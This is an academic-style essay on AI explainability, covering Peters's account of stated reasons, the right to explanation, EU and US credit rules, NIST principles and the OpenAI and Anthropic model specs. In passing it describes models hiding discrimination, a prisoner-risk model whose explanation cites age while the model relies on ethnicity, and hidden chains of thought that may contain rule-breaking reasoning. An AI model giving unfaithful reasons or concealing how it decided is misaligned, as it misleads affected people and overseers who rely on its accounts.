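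He finds support in later choice-blindness studies. When Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same two faces again, people kept selecting the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had first picked. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect with political attitudes in 2018. They had people rate a policy statement, then falsely told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite claim. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a view they had never expressed. The shift in their attitudes was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

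These results show people sticking to a choice after defending it. Peters claims that people also go on to apply the reason they gave to later choices. Better evidence for that would come from new cases, for instance if someone who said she liked a face for its smile then preferred smiling faces in other pairs.

Peters illustrates the contrast with a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. In its records, criminal history, age and ethnicity are correlated. The model relies on ethnicity, but a separate explanation method attributes a prediction to the prisoner's age.

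Suppose, hypothetically, that the model uses only ethnicity but its explanation cites age, and that both criteria give the same answer for 80 of every 100 prisoners. People who trust the explanation will predict 80 of the 100 outputs correctly. Their predictions won't improve until a programmer finds the error. An official who went by ethnicity but cited age would be equally unpredictable at first. If she then held herself to her stated reason, she would start to go by age, and people could predict all of her later decisions.

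An explanation method can't bring about this change, because it has no effect on the model it explains. Peters adds that letting the method alter the model would usually defeat the purpose of using a complex model. He grants, for the sake of argument, that complex models are more accurate. Forcing such a model to follow a simple explanation would sacrifice that accuracy.

Peters's reply helps the first prisoner less. If the official judged him by his ethnicity, her later consistency doesn't make the reason she gave him true. Peters acknowledges that nobody can change the cause of a past decision, but this prisoner wants to appeal a past decision. The official's consistency could even make the appeal harder, because anyone who checked her later decisions would find that she does judge by age.

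People rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, and Peters also infers from this that stated reasons are mostly reliable. But people can only notice an inconsistency if they see several decisions, and a loan applicant usually sees one. A loan officer could cite a short credit history when rejecting one applicant and a low income when rejecting the next, and neither would learn that he had approved a friend with both. The argument works better in medicine and the courts, where, as Peters says, other people check decisions more closely.

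Peters also compares networks with expert intuition. A doctor first learns explicit rules and applies them deliberately. With practice she recognises cases at once and may eventually be unable to say which rule she is using. Her judgement is then opaque, but it grew out of reasons that she and her teachers had examined, whereas a network finds correlations in data largely by itself. Peters concedes that experts can absorb prejudices in the same way. A network that learns from doctors' past diagnoses could inherit some of their good reasons along with their prejudices, so the difference is one of degree.

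If Peters is right, designing AI explanations to sound like a person's reasons is risky. Patients trust a doctor's reasons partly because they assume she will go on acting on them, and they are likely to extend that trust to a system that can't do so. He recommends telling people about the difference, but notes that they may then stop trusting systems that are very accurate. As far as he knew in 2022, no study had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

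### Other grounds for asking more of machines

According to Peters, Jocelyn Maclure answers the equal opacity argument by saying that judicial norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds, and that automated decisions lack this support. Zerilli and colleagues had doubted how much such checks achieve. They cite research finding that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and a study in which people were more willing to let someone into a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies".

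They admit that a photocopier queue differs from a high-level committee. People in a queue may accept an empty reason because the favour is so small, whereas a reviewing court has the time and the duty to examine reasons more closely. Still, Maclure's point is more about the arrangements around a decision than about who makes it. An institution could also review a lender's automated refusals, if the lender gave it enough information to do so.

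Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. Explaining this by saying that the system believed the plane was going up leaves out the fact that would help prevent another crash, which is that the designers had made the system depend heavily on one sensor.

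Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that facts about design sometimes explain human conduct too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But they argue that people can usually find out more about a machine's design than about a brain's. People can also change a machine's design more easily, so they bear more responsibility for what the machine does. Günther and Kasirzadeh thus argue that machines can be more transparent than people. Zerilli and colleagues had written that they knew of nobody who had made that argument.

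The argument that machines should be easier to explain than people, since people design them, fits an aircraft's control system better than a neural network, because training sets a network's weights and nobody chooses them one by one. But networks are easier to test than people. Researchers can give a network the same application with one detail changed, as they do when they plant a cue, whereas nobody can make a loan officer forget an applicant and judge her afresh. When a test like this takes little effort, "people couldn't do it either" is a poor excuse for not running it on a machine.

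Their other argument is that some models have no reasons that anyone could state. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values and relies on a combination such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

Nobody knows how to turn this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". The third premise of the equal opacity argument is false for a model like this, because an explanation in terms of beliefs would only approximate what the model does, and nobody could check how closely. It is less clear how many models are like this. Researchers have found recognisable features in large language models, but have also mislabelled many.

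In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill objects to that argument even on the assumption that machines are as transparent as people, because the processes that remain hidden may be very different. Hill argues that people's hidden processes evolved slowly in similar environments, so they are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals, so equally opaque systems can have much stranger hidden processes. Hill mentions fears that an AI system could carry out its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, and the more immediate worry that models will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

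Ordinary errors support the same point. One classifier identified a tumour by a text mark at the edge of the image, which a pathologist would not do. When a pathologist gives her reasons, a patient can assume that whatever she left out is more or less familiar, but can't assume this of the classifier. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if people had watched one slowly changing kind of AI for a long time and found it as predictable as a person. So the argument supports asking more of systems because they are new and unfamiliar, not because they are machines.

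### When the same system decides and explains

Peters wrote about explanation methods that are separate from the model they explain. A language model can explain its own recommendations, and an explanation can affect its later answers because the model generates them from the conversation so far. Experiments that alter a chain of thought show that such text can change an answer, though on some tasks it rarely does.

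Suppose the lender has the model assess 40 applications in one conversation. The model refuses the first applicant and writes that her credit history is too short. That sentence may lead it to refuse later applicants with short histories, even if something else caused the first refusal. Its stated reason would then become more accurate as the conversation went on, much as Peters describes happening in people.

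The lender might not want this, because in a single conversation the twentieth applicant's chances depend partly on what the model happened to write about the first. If the lender opened a new conversation for each applicant, all 40 would face the same model with the same instructions. An official who holds himself to an invented reason creates the same unfairness, a drawback of self-regulation that Peters doesn't discuss.

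The influence ends with the conversation unless the deployer stores the reason and adds it to the input of a new one, because running a language model doesn't change its weights. If the lender uses a trained copy to explain the original model, the reason has no influence even within a conversation, because the copy's words never reach the model that decides. This is the separation Peters had in mind.

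Language models also don't face social pressure to be consistent. If an applicant points out an inconsistency, a model may apologise and correct itself, but it has no reputation to protect when it talks to the next applicant. The criticism has to reach the lender or the developer, whom courts may hold to what a chatbot said. Zerilli and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that penalties exist to counter bad human motives, which machines don't have. Their reply addresses misconduct, but on Peters's account criticism also keeps people's conduct in line with their words, and a model with no bad motives can still contradict what it said earlier.

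In experiments by Chen and colleagues, readers of GPT-4's explanations could usually predict its answers to related questions. This is some evidence of how consistent models are, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 gave those answers because of the reasons it had stated. One underlying tendency could have produced both the explanation and the later answers, and the model might have given the same answers without explaining anything.

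To detect self-regulation, researchers would have to compare two versions of a conversation, one in which the model gives a decision and a reason, and one in which it gives only the decision. Both versions then continue with the same new cases. If the model follows the reason in 90 of 100 cases after stating it, and in 75 when it hasn't, stating the reason has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. Researchers could then present the new cases in a fresh conversation. With the same weights and nothing stored, any remaining difference would be due to chance, whereas a person's commitment would probably carry over to a new conversation.

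### Brandom's standard

Robert Brandom requires more than consistency from someone who gives a reason. As Muhammad explains the theory, other people keep score of the commitments a speaker takes on. If she can't answer a challenge to a claim, she loses her entitlement to keep asserting it and relying on it.

What a claim commits someone to depends on what else she accepts. Redness is a reason to think a berry is ripe if it's a raspberry, but unripe if it's a blackberry. People are also committed to consequences they haven't noticed. Suppose the explanation from the lender's model is that a short credit history counts against the applicant because it contains little evidence that she repays her debts. That explanation commits the model to giving weight to other good evidence that she does, such as foreign credit records, even if they have never appeared in its output.

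Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet against this standard in November 2025 with one question and two challenges. The question was whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose, and that such companions can bring comfort but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that a ban would be disproportionate and that regulation would be better.

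The first challenge asked the model to reconsider in stronger terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, pointing out that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than banning them. Muhammad objects that the model needed to defend this comparison. If companies are exploiting lonely people, the users' choices are less free than the first answer assumed. The model also didn't explain why exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban.

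For the second challenge, the model had to suppose that long-term studies showed AI companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. It agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claims and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never withdrew the claim about genuine comfort, and it mostly treated the studies as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how someone should revise a view than at revising its own.

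This is one conversation, and the second result can be read more charitably. Muhammad had made the studies up for the test, so "if the data showed" described them accurately. Companions could also comfort people and still harm users on average, so a careful person might have kept the claim about comfort and changed only the conclusion about policy. The first challenge is better evidence, because the model had accepted the new concerns as real and still didn't say how they affected its argument from free choice.

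Muhammad considers the objection that most people would also fail this standard, because they forget what they have said, miss contradictions, and pass off a change of mind as "nuance". This is the equal opacity argument applied to commitments instead of causes. Muhammad concedes that the standard is strict and that looser ones would count many models' explanations as reasons. But people who forget what they said are still answerable for it. A colleague can remind the loan officer next week of the reason he gave today, and he will have to defend it, withdraw it or look unreliable.

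For the lender's model to qualify, its stated reason would have to govern how it treats other applicants, including those in new conversations. The model would also have to accept implications of that reason that it hadn't mentioned. If someone refuted the reason, the model would have to acknowledge this plainly and stop relying on the reason in that conversation and all others.

A lender could do much of this outside the model. It could store the reasons its model gives, check new decisions against them, and have staff correct the model or its decisions when the two conflict. The lender would then be keeping the commitment, and the applicant could hold the lender to the reason in her letter. Muhammad likewise wants responsibility to stay with people and institutions, and warns that explanations nobody has to answer for can shift it away from them.

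## The right to an explanation and official standards

If a lender stands by the reasons in its letters, applicants can hold it to them, but it might prefer to give no reasons. If applicants have a right to an explanation, the lender must provide one even when that is expensive or embarrassing. Philosophers disagree about whether people have such a right. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have created versions of it for some decisions, and these versions differ in what counts as an explanation.

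### Vredenburgh's case for a right

Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which schoolteachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares people in their position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't appeal the verdict, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by behaving differently.

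He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to have a say in the rules, plan one's conduct to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. People need these abilities most when dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute something as important as credit. The argument applies equally to decisions made by computers and to those made by bank staff following a secret rulebook.

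Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify the limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest against a real threat, that it does this better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject it because of the burdens it imposes.

One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness instead of explanations. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer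 uses it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. She needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant before she can dispute it.

Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Our lender would have to tell the applicant that it refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 30%, and explain why it treats a short credit history as a sign of risk. To help people plan, it should also explain what generally enables borrowers to repay and which signs of this count in an applicant's favour.

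This differs from a counterfactual about the model. Vredenburgh prefers facts about repayment partly because people who know only what a system measures may try to raise their score without improving what it is meant to track. A university, for example, could build recreation facilities to rise in a ranking without improving its students' welfare. But our applicant may already be a reliable borrower who lacks only the record to prove it. The useful part of an explanation for her is the rule that a long history counts.

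### The cost of useful explanations

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma in which simple explanations may be too vague to use, while explanations that the lender tailors to each person may cost too much. She answers that a description of the general rules is often enough, as long as people can also get free help from an expert.

Her example is an Australian government system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half, when she claims benefits. The system would calculate that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and the government could demand money back. Campaigners publicised the general method, and people used that information to correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own cases.

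The example works because the mistake was in the rule. If a lender has wrongly recorded an applicant's income as low, she needs to see the data about her as well as the rules to find the error. The free expert might find it for her. Caseworkers in Indiana used to give similar help to people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" and wanted to know which document was missing. After the state automated the process, these people had nobody to call, according to a senator Vredenburgh quotes.

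A neural network may not have rules that anyone can state accurately. Vredenburgh suggests describing it with a simpler model, but this can mislead people in the same way LIME can. She accepts that a decision-maker could exploit this to give people an illusion of understanding. Where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she thinks the right should rule out systems that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. She allows rougher explanations for decisions that distribute benefits.

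She uses American law to illustrate the difference. Lenders must explain every refusal of credit, but employers have to justify a hiring practice only when there is evidence of discrimination, such as a large gap between groups. Under one official rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify its procedure.

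Even a good explanation helps some people more than others. In a talk in the philtechtalks series, Vredenburgh raised the worry that a right to explanation is objectionably inegalitarian, at least in consumer credit. This could happen if two refused applicants are both told, accurately, that they need $10,000 more in savings, but only one has relatives who can lend it and so can get the loan.

### Taylor's doubts and the turn to outcomes

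Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good reasons to want explanations. Explanations can make decisions transparent, help people check for unfairness and wider social harm, and help them pursue their own goals. She doubts that automated systems can supply explanations that do all this.

In her example, a lender refuses someone a mortgage and tells them that their lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. That may be enough for them to plan their next application. To judge whether the refusal was fair, they also need to know why loan history counts. It might show that people use credit responsibly, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth, in which case the lender could be entrenching inequality.

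Taylor makes the same point about a video that YouTube recommends because it resembles what someone has already watched. That explanation no longer sounds harmless once the viewer learns that the videos are about conspiracy theories and that people who watch them are more likely to binge-watch.

Taylor concludes that people sometimes need to know the reasons behind a decision as well as the factors that made a difference to it. An automated system has no motivating reasons, and she compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company may have reasons but often keeps them secret. The factors that made a difference may be impossible to identify in a complex system, and it doesn't help an applicant if someone could identify them only in principle. A full right to explanation would also expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced.

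Taylor recommends judging automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes courts more racist, that is reason enough to act, however the system reached its decisions. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which starts from what women face rather than what misogynists think.

But much of what Taylor's mortgage applicant wants to know doesn't require the model to have reasons. The lender can say why it collected data on loan history, and anyone with its records can check whether loan history predicts default among equally wealthy people. Suppose that among applicants with a good income, 10% of those with a long loan history default, compared with 25% of those with a short one. Then loan history isn't just a stand-in for income. If the lender keeps such figures secret, a law can require it to disclose them.

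Focusing on outcomes helps reveal unfairness across many decisions, but it does little for one applicant with a typing error in her file. The lender could have excellent overall results and still be wrong to refuse her. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve each of the original motives.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases there is no right to an explanation. It considers a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the need for public justification, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. It argues that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than the alternatives to get what people want from it. It also objects that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar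 choices in social and scientific policy.

They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Rarity alone seems a weak objection. Most appealable decisions are correct, and we still let people appeal because nobody can tell in advance who will need to. The applicant with the wrong income on file doesn't know she is an exception until she sees the file. This more clearly supports a right to see one's data than a right to have the model explained, though she also has to know whether the error affected the result.

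### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers and doctors argue that a reliable system needs no explanation, because what matters is how often it is right. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions.

In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those helped by a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those without it, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those using one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

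These studies show that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman reports that people who see the usual feature scores or counterfactuals do little or no better. He thinks these methods fail because they don't give people real understanding of the system. That may be right, but it makes the benefit of explanations hard to test, since any explanation that doesn't help can be called not good enough. His better evidence is a few studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed explanations to make answers easier to check.

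Buijsman also gives reasons that don't depend on results. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people subject to power must be able to establish that those who hold it use it legitimately. On this view, an opaque system could be objectionable even if it made the best possible decisions. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would let people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't let our applicant dispute the reasoning in her own case. She may want to do that even if she agrees with the lender about every fact.

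Because good explanations of complex models are often unavailable, Buijsman proposes requiring that the decision be explainable even if the model is not. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. If a claim is rejected, the claimant can then ask a person why.

Our lender could let its model approve everyone at or below 30% and send the other applications to a loan officer, who would see the form but not the 40%. If he refused the applicant, his reasons would be the explanation, so the lender wouldn't need to explain the network. But he would know that the model hadn't approved any of the applications he received, and might refuse more readily because of it. His stated reasons could also be invented, like those of the officer who disliked an applicant's manner. And if he predicts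 default less well than the model, some people who would have repaid will lose their loans.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its non-binding introductory text mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The binding Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of a particular decision or only a general description of the system.

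The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, reports that CK's credit score was good, so the refusal was puzzling.

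The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to produce her credit profile. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, this means that CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

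The complete calculation is the most faithful record of what a model did, but it isn't an adequate explanation because the person can't understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can usually produce by running its model again with different data. Because the court also requires the company to explain which data it used, our applicant could find the wrong income entry and learn what difference it made.

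Companies often refuse to explain their scores because the method is a trade secret, but under the ruling they can't refuse outright. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's in access. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (cdbf.ch) says the company has to explain its algorithm without disclosing it. The authority may see more than the applicant does, which helps when a lender's explanation is selective or false.

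If our lender buys its estimates from a credit agency, the duty to explain can fall on the agency, which knows how the score works. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, the CJEU ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. This prevents the two companies from easily avoiding the duty by saying that the lender's staff make the decisions and the agency only calculates scores.

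From 20 November 2026, Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive will also require lenders that use automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness to give that person a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment on request. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The person can give their own view and ask for a human to review the assessment. The article applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal.

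The EU's AI Act adds two rules. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness, transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use their outputs properly. This would help our lender understand its model, but it gives the applicant nothing directly. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, but only where no other EU law already provides such a right.

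An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date may differ, but it also applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

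### What American lenders must say

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific, principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach the required score isn't enough. In practice, lenders usually give no more than four reasons, often in standard phrases saying, for example, that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with her credit limits.

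The official commentary on the regulation requires explanations to be faithful. Lenders must name factors that their scoring system actually used, and may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice may say "length of credit history" without saying that the applicant's history was too short.

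The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. This choice can change the answer, just as changing the reference applicant changed the Shapley values for our loan model. The approved applicant closest to the limit is her colleague with a good income and a short history. Compared with him, her history has a share of 0, so the lender could name only her income. Compared with all four kinds of applicant, her history has a larger share than her income (9.375 points against 6.875), so the lender could put history first. Regulators had simpler scorecards in mind, which add up points for each factor and have no interactions. For a model like this one, the safest notice would name both factors, since improving either would have got her the loan.

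In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. An agency can withdraw guidance like this much more easily than a regulation, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the guidance.

### Which explanations would satisfy these rules

The rulings and regulations don't discuss our loan model, but they make it fairly clear which letters to the refused applicant would fail.

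| What the lender sends | EU right of access after *CK* | US refusal notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | Not enough | Not enough |
| Every weight and calculation in the model | Not enough | Not enough without stated reasons |
| "Income; length of credit history" | Probably not enough | Enough |
| Her recorded data, and the result with a good income or a long history | Probably enough | Enough if it names both as the reasons |
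| A plausible reason that the model didn't use | Not enough | Not enough |

The last row would cover a letter that cited her short history when the model had used only her postcode. But she would have trouble proving the letter false unless an authority or a court obtained the model.

A language model's account of its own recommendation has the same problem. Neither set of rules forbids a lender from using such an account in a letter. But the lender would be responsible for the account's accuracy, and so would have to test it on altered applications before sending the letter.

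None of the legal rules in the table requires the lender to defend its 30% limit to her, although Vredenburgh would want the lender to give its main reasons for the limit. An applicant who thinks the limit itself is unfair would have to turn to discrimination law or the lender's regulator, and an explanation of her own refusal might not give her enough evidence for either.

French law requires more detail from public bodies. When one bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from, and what weights it applied to their situation. This applies even when the algorithm only advised an official. A complete answer could be very informative for a points system that allocates school places but almost unreadable for a neural network with millions of weights.

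### Standards without a pass mark

Official bodies have also tried to say in general what a good explanation is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
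- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST's accuracy principle requires explanations to be faithful, which it keeps separate from whether the output is accurate. The knowledge limits principle also addresses whether the model should give an output at all, which explanations of single outputs usually leave out. If our lender's model had learned only from people with domestic credit records, it should decline to score someone whose ten years of repayments were all abroad, instead of explaining that her history is short.

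NIST doesn't say how accurate an explanation must be or how many of its readers must understand it. NIST's principles can also conflict, since a more accurate explanation may be harder to understand. It leaves the people who build and use the system to decide how to balance them.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers objectives and approaches for explaining machine learning, and can help a developer choose a method and describe its purpose. But a lender couldn't use the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 to decide whether a factor with a share of 6.875 points is important enough to mention.

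A single pass mark for every system would probably be a mistake, because a score from a test that deletes words from a model's input can't be compared with the share of applicants who correctly predict a lender's next decision. But a regulator could set a pass mark for a narrow use. For instance, it could require that at least 90 of every 100 refused applicants who read a lender's letter can correctly say whether one specified change would have got them the loan. A lender could test that cheaply, and the regulator could repeat the test.

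The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose offer a different way to make the requirement more definite, because they state the conditions under which an explanation holds. For a counterfactual, one of these conditions is stability. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant x, where higher is better, and let t be the score needed for a loan. A counterfactual c is stable if there are lower and upper limits l and u around it such that

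f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

where each feature has its own limits. Suppose the bank that advised a 32-year-old to raise her balance to $14,000 calculates that it would approve anyone aged 30 to 36 with an income of $45,000 to $60,000 and a balance of $13,000 to $20,000. She can save for two years and get a modest pay rise without leaving this region. If the age limit were 33, the card would warn her that the advice will expire before she has saved the money.

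Günther and colleagues also want the card to state whether the same advice holds for similar applicants. Their card for a German credit model includes such a statement for people under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks. Someone who helps many refused applicants could use these statements to check whether the lender treats those applicants consistently.

They suggest that cards could help providers meet some of the AI Act's requirements. The cards would fit Article 86, since advice that misleads people about what to do next is hardly "meaningful". But that article doesn't mention guarantees of this kind, and a court could accept much less. A bank can also replace its model during the two years the applicant is saving, and then the card may no longer be true. To protect her, the bank would have to promise to honour its advice for a stated period, which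 is a commitment about its conduct and not a fact about the model.

### Outputs that the rules leave out

Most answers from chatbots fall outside these rules. The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions apply only if someone uses the output to make a decision that seriously affects a person. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that a deployer makes based on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems. The American rule on giving reasons concerns credit.

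Suppose our applicant had asked a general-purpose chatbot whether to apply for the loan, and it had advised her not to because her credit history was too short. She might miss out on the loan, just as if the lender had refused her. But no lender has made a decision about her, so these rules give her no right to learn why the chatbot gave that answer. The same is true of someone who asks about a symptom, a contract or a sum. The GDPR still lets the applicant ask what personal data the chatbot's provider holds about her, but that wouldn't explain the answer.

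If a loan officer pasted her application into the same chatbot and followed its recommendation, he might be drawing so strongly on the output that it would count as an automated decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. The Consumer Credit Directive would probably cover the assessment either way. If either applied, the lender would owe her an explanation of an output from a model that it didn't build and whose weights it may be unable to inspect. It could rerun the model on altered applications, but it would depend on the chatbot's developer for anything more.

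## Developers' norms as causes, justifications and standards

Without opening up the model, the chatbot's developer can give the lender the rules it wants the model to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution. An assistant that refuses a request may also say that its guidelines forbid it, and many users would take that as a full explanation. To judge whether it is one, they would need to know which rule the assistant means and whether that rule contributed to the refusal.

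### What "developers' norms" can mean

Sometimes the norm is the function the developer intended. OpenAI (2025) lists incorrect medication doses among a model's "execution errors", in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. If an assistant writes 500 milligrams where the right dose is 50, the intended function makes the answer an error but doesn't explain why the model wrote 500. Knowing the intended function does help people tell which strange outputs the developer wanted, which is why Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first Model Spec.

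The norm can also be a written rule for the model's conduct. OpenAI ranks these rules by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules and messages, the instructions of deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers), the requests of users, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. "My guidelines forbid it" could therefore refer to a rule from OpenAI or from the business running the assistant. Anthropic gives its model Claude both a constitution and more specific guidelines. According to *Claude's new constitution*, these guidelines often contain knowledge that Claude lacks by default and should never conflict with the constitution.

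A company's goals aren't always rules for its model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. That goal may explain why OpenAI wrote a rule, but a model that cited that goal as its own reason for refusing a request would misdescribe how OpenAI wants it to decide.

Finally, some rules cover how a model should explain itself, such as a rule against lying about its reasons, and only these rules set a standard for explanations.

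### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a model's explanations

OpenAI announced the current edition of its rules on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the Spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For example, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but must make that assumption visible and let the person correct it.

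Other examples concern the reasons a model gives to third parties. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells ChatGPT she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. In another example, an airline will waive a $150 fee only for bereaved travellers, and the model may not invent a death in the family to get the waiver. So OpenAI lets the model give a partial reason as long as it is true.

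The October 2025 edition is more explicit about what a model may withhold. OpenAI lets some models reason in a hidden chain of thought, which users see at most in summary. It says the text may contain reasoning that breaks the rules and could benefit competitors. The edition also allows a model to keep its instructions confidential, but not to deny having them or lie about their contents. If a user asks how the model reached an answer, it must not mislead them about its reasoning. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary that compares the new edition with its predecessor, finds the two similar in philosophy and practice.

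Anthropic goes further on stated reasoning. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory but should lead into the final response and reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's position on withheld instructions is close to OpenAI's. Claude may decline to reveal a deployer's instructions but may not deceive users about them. Whatever the deployer wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

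An assistant could thus reply "I can't help with that here" and satisfy both companies. The reply is honest and useful, but it doesn't include a reason that the user could assess or dispute.

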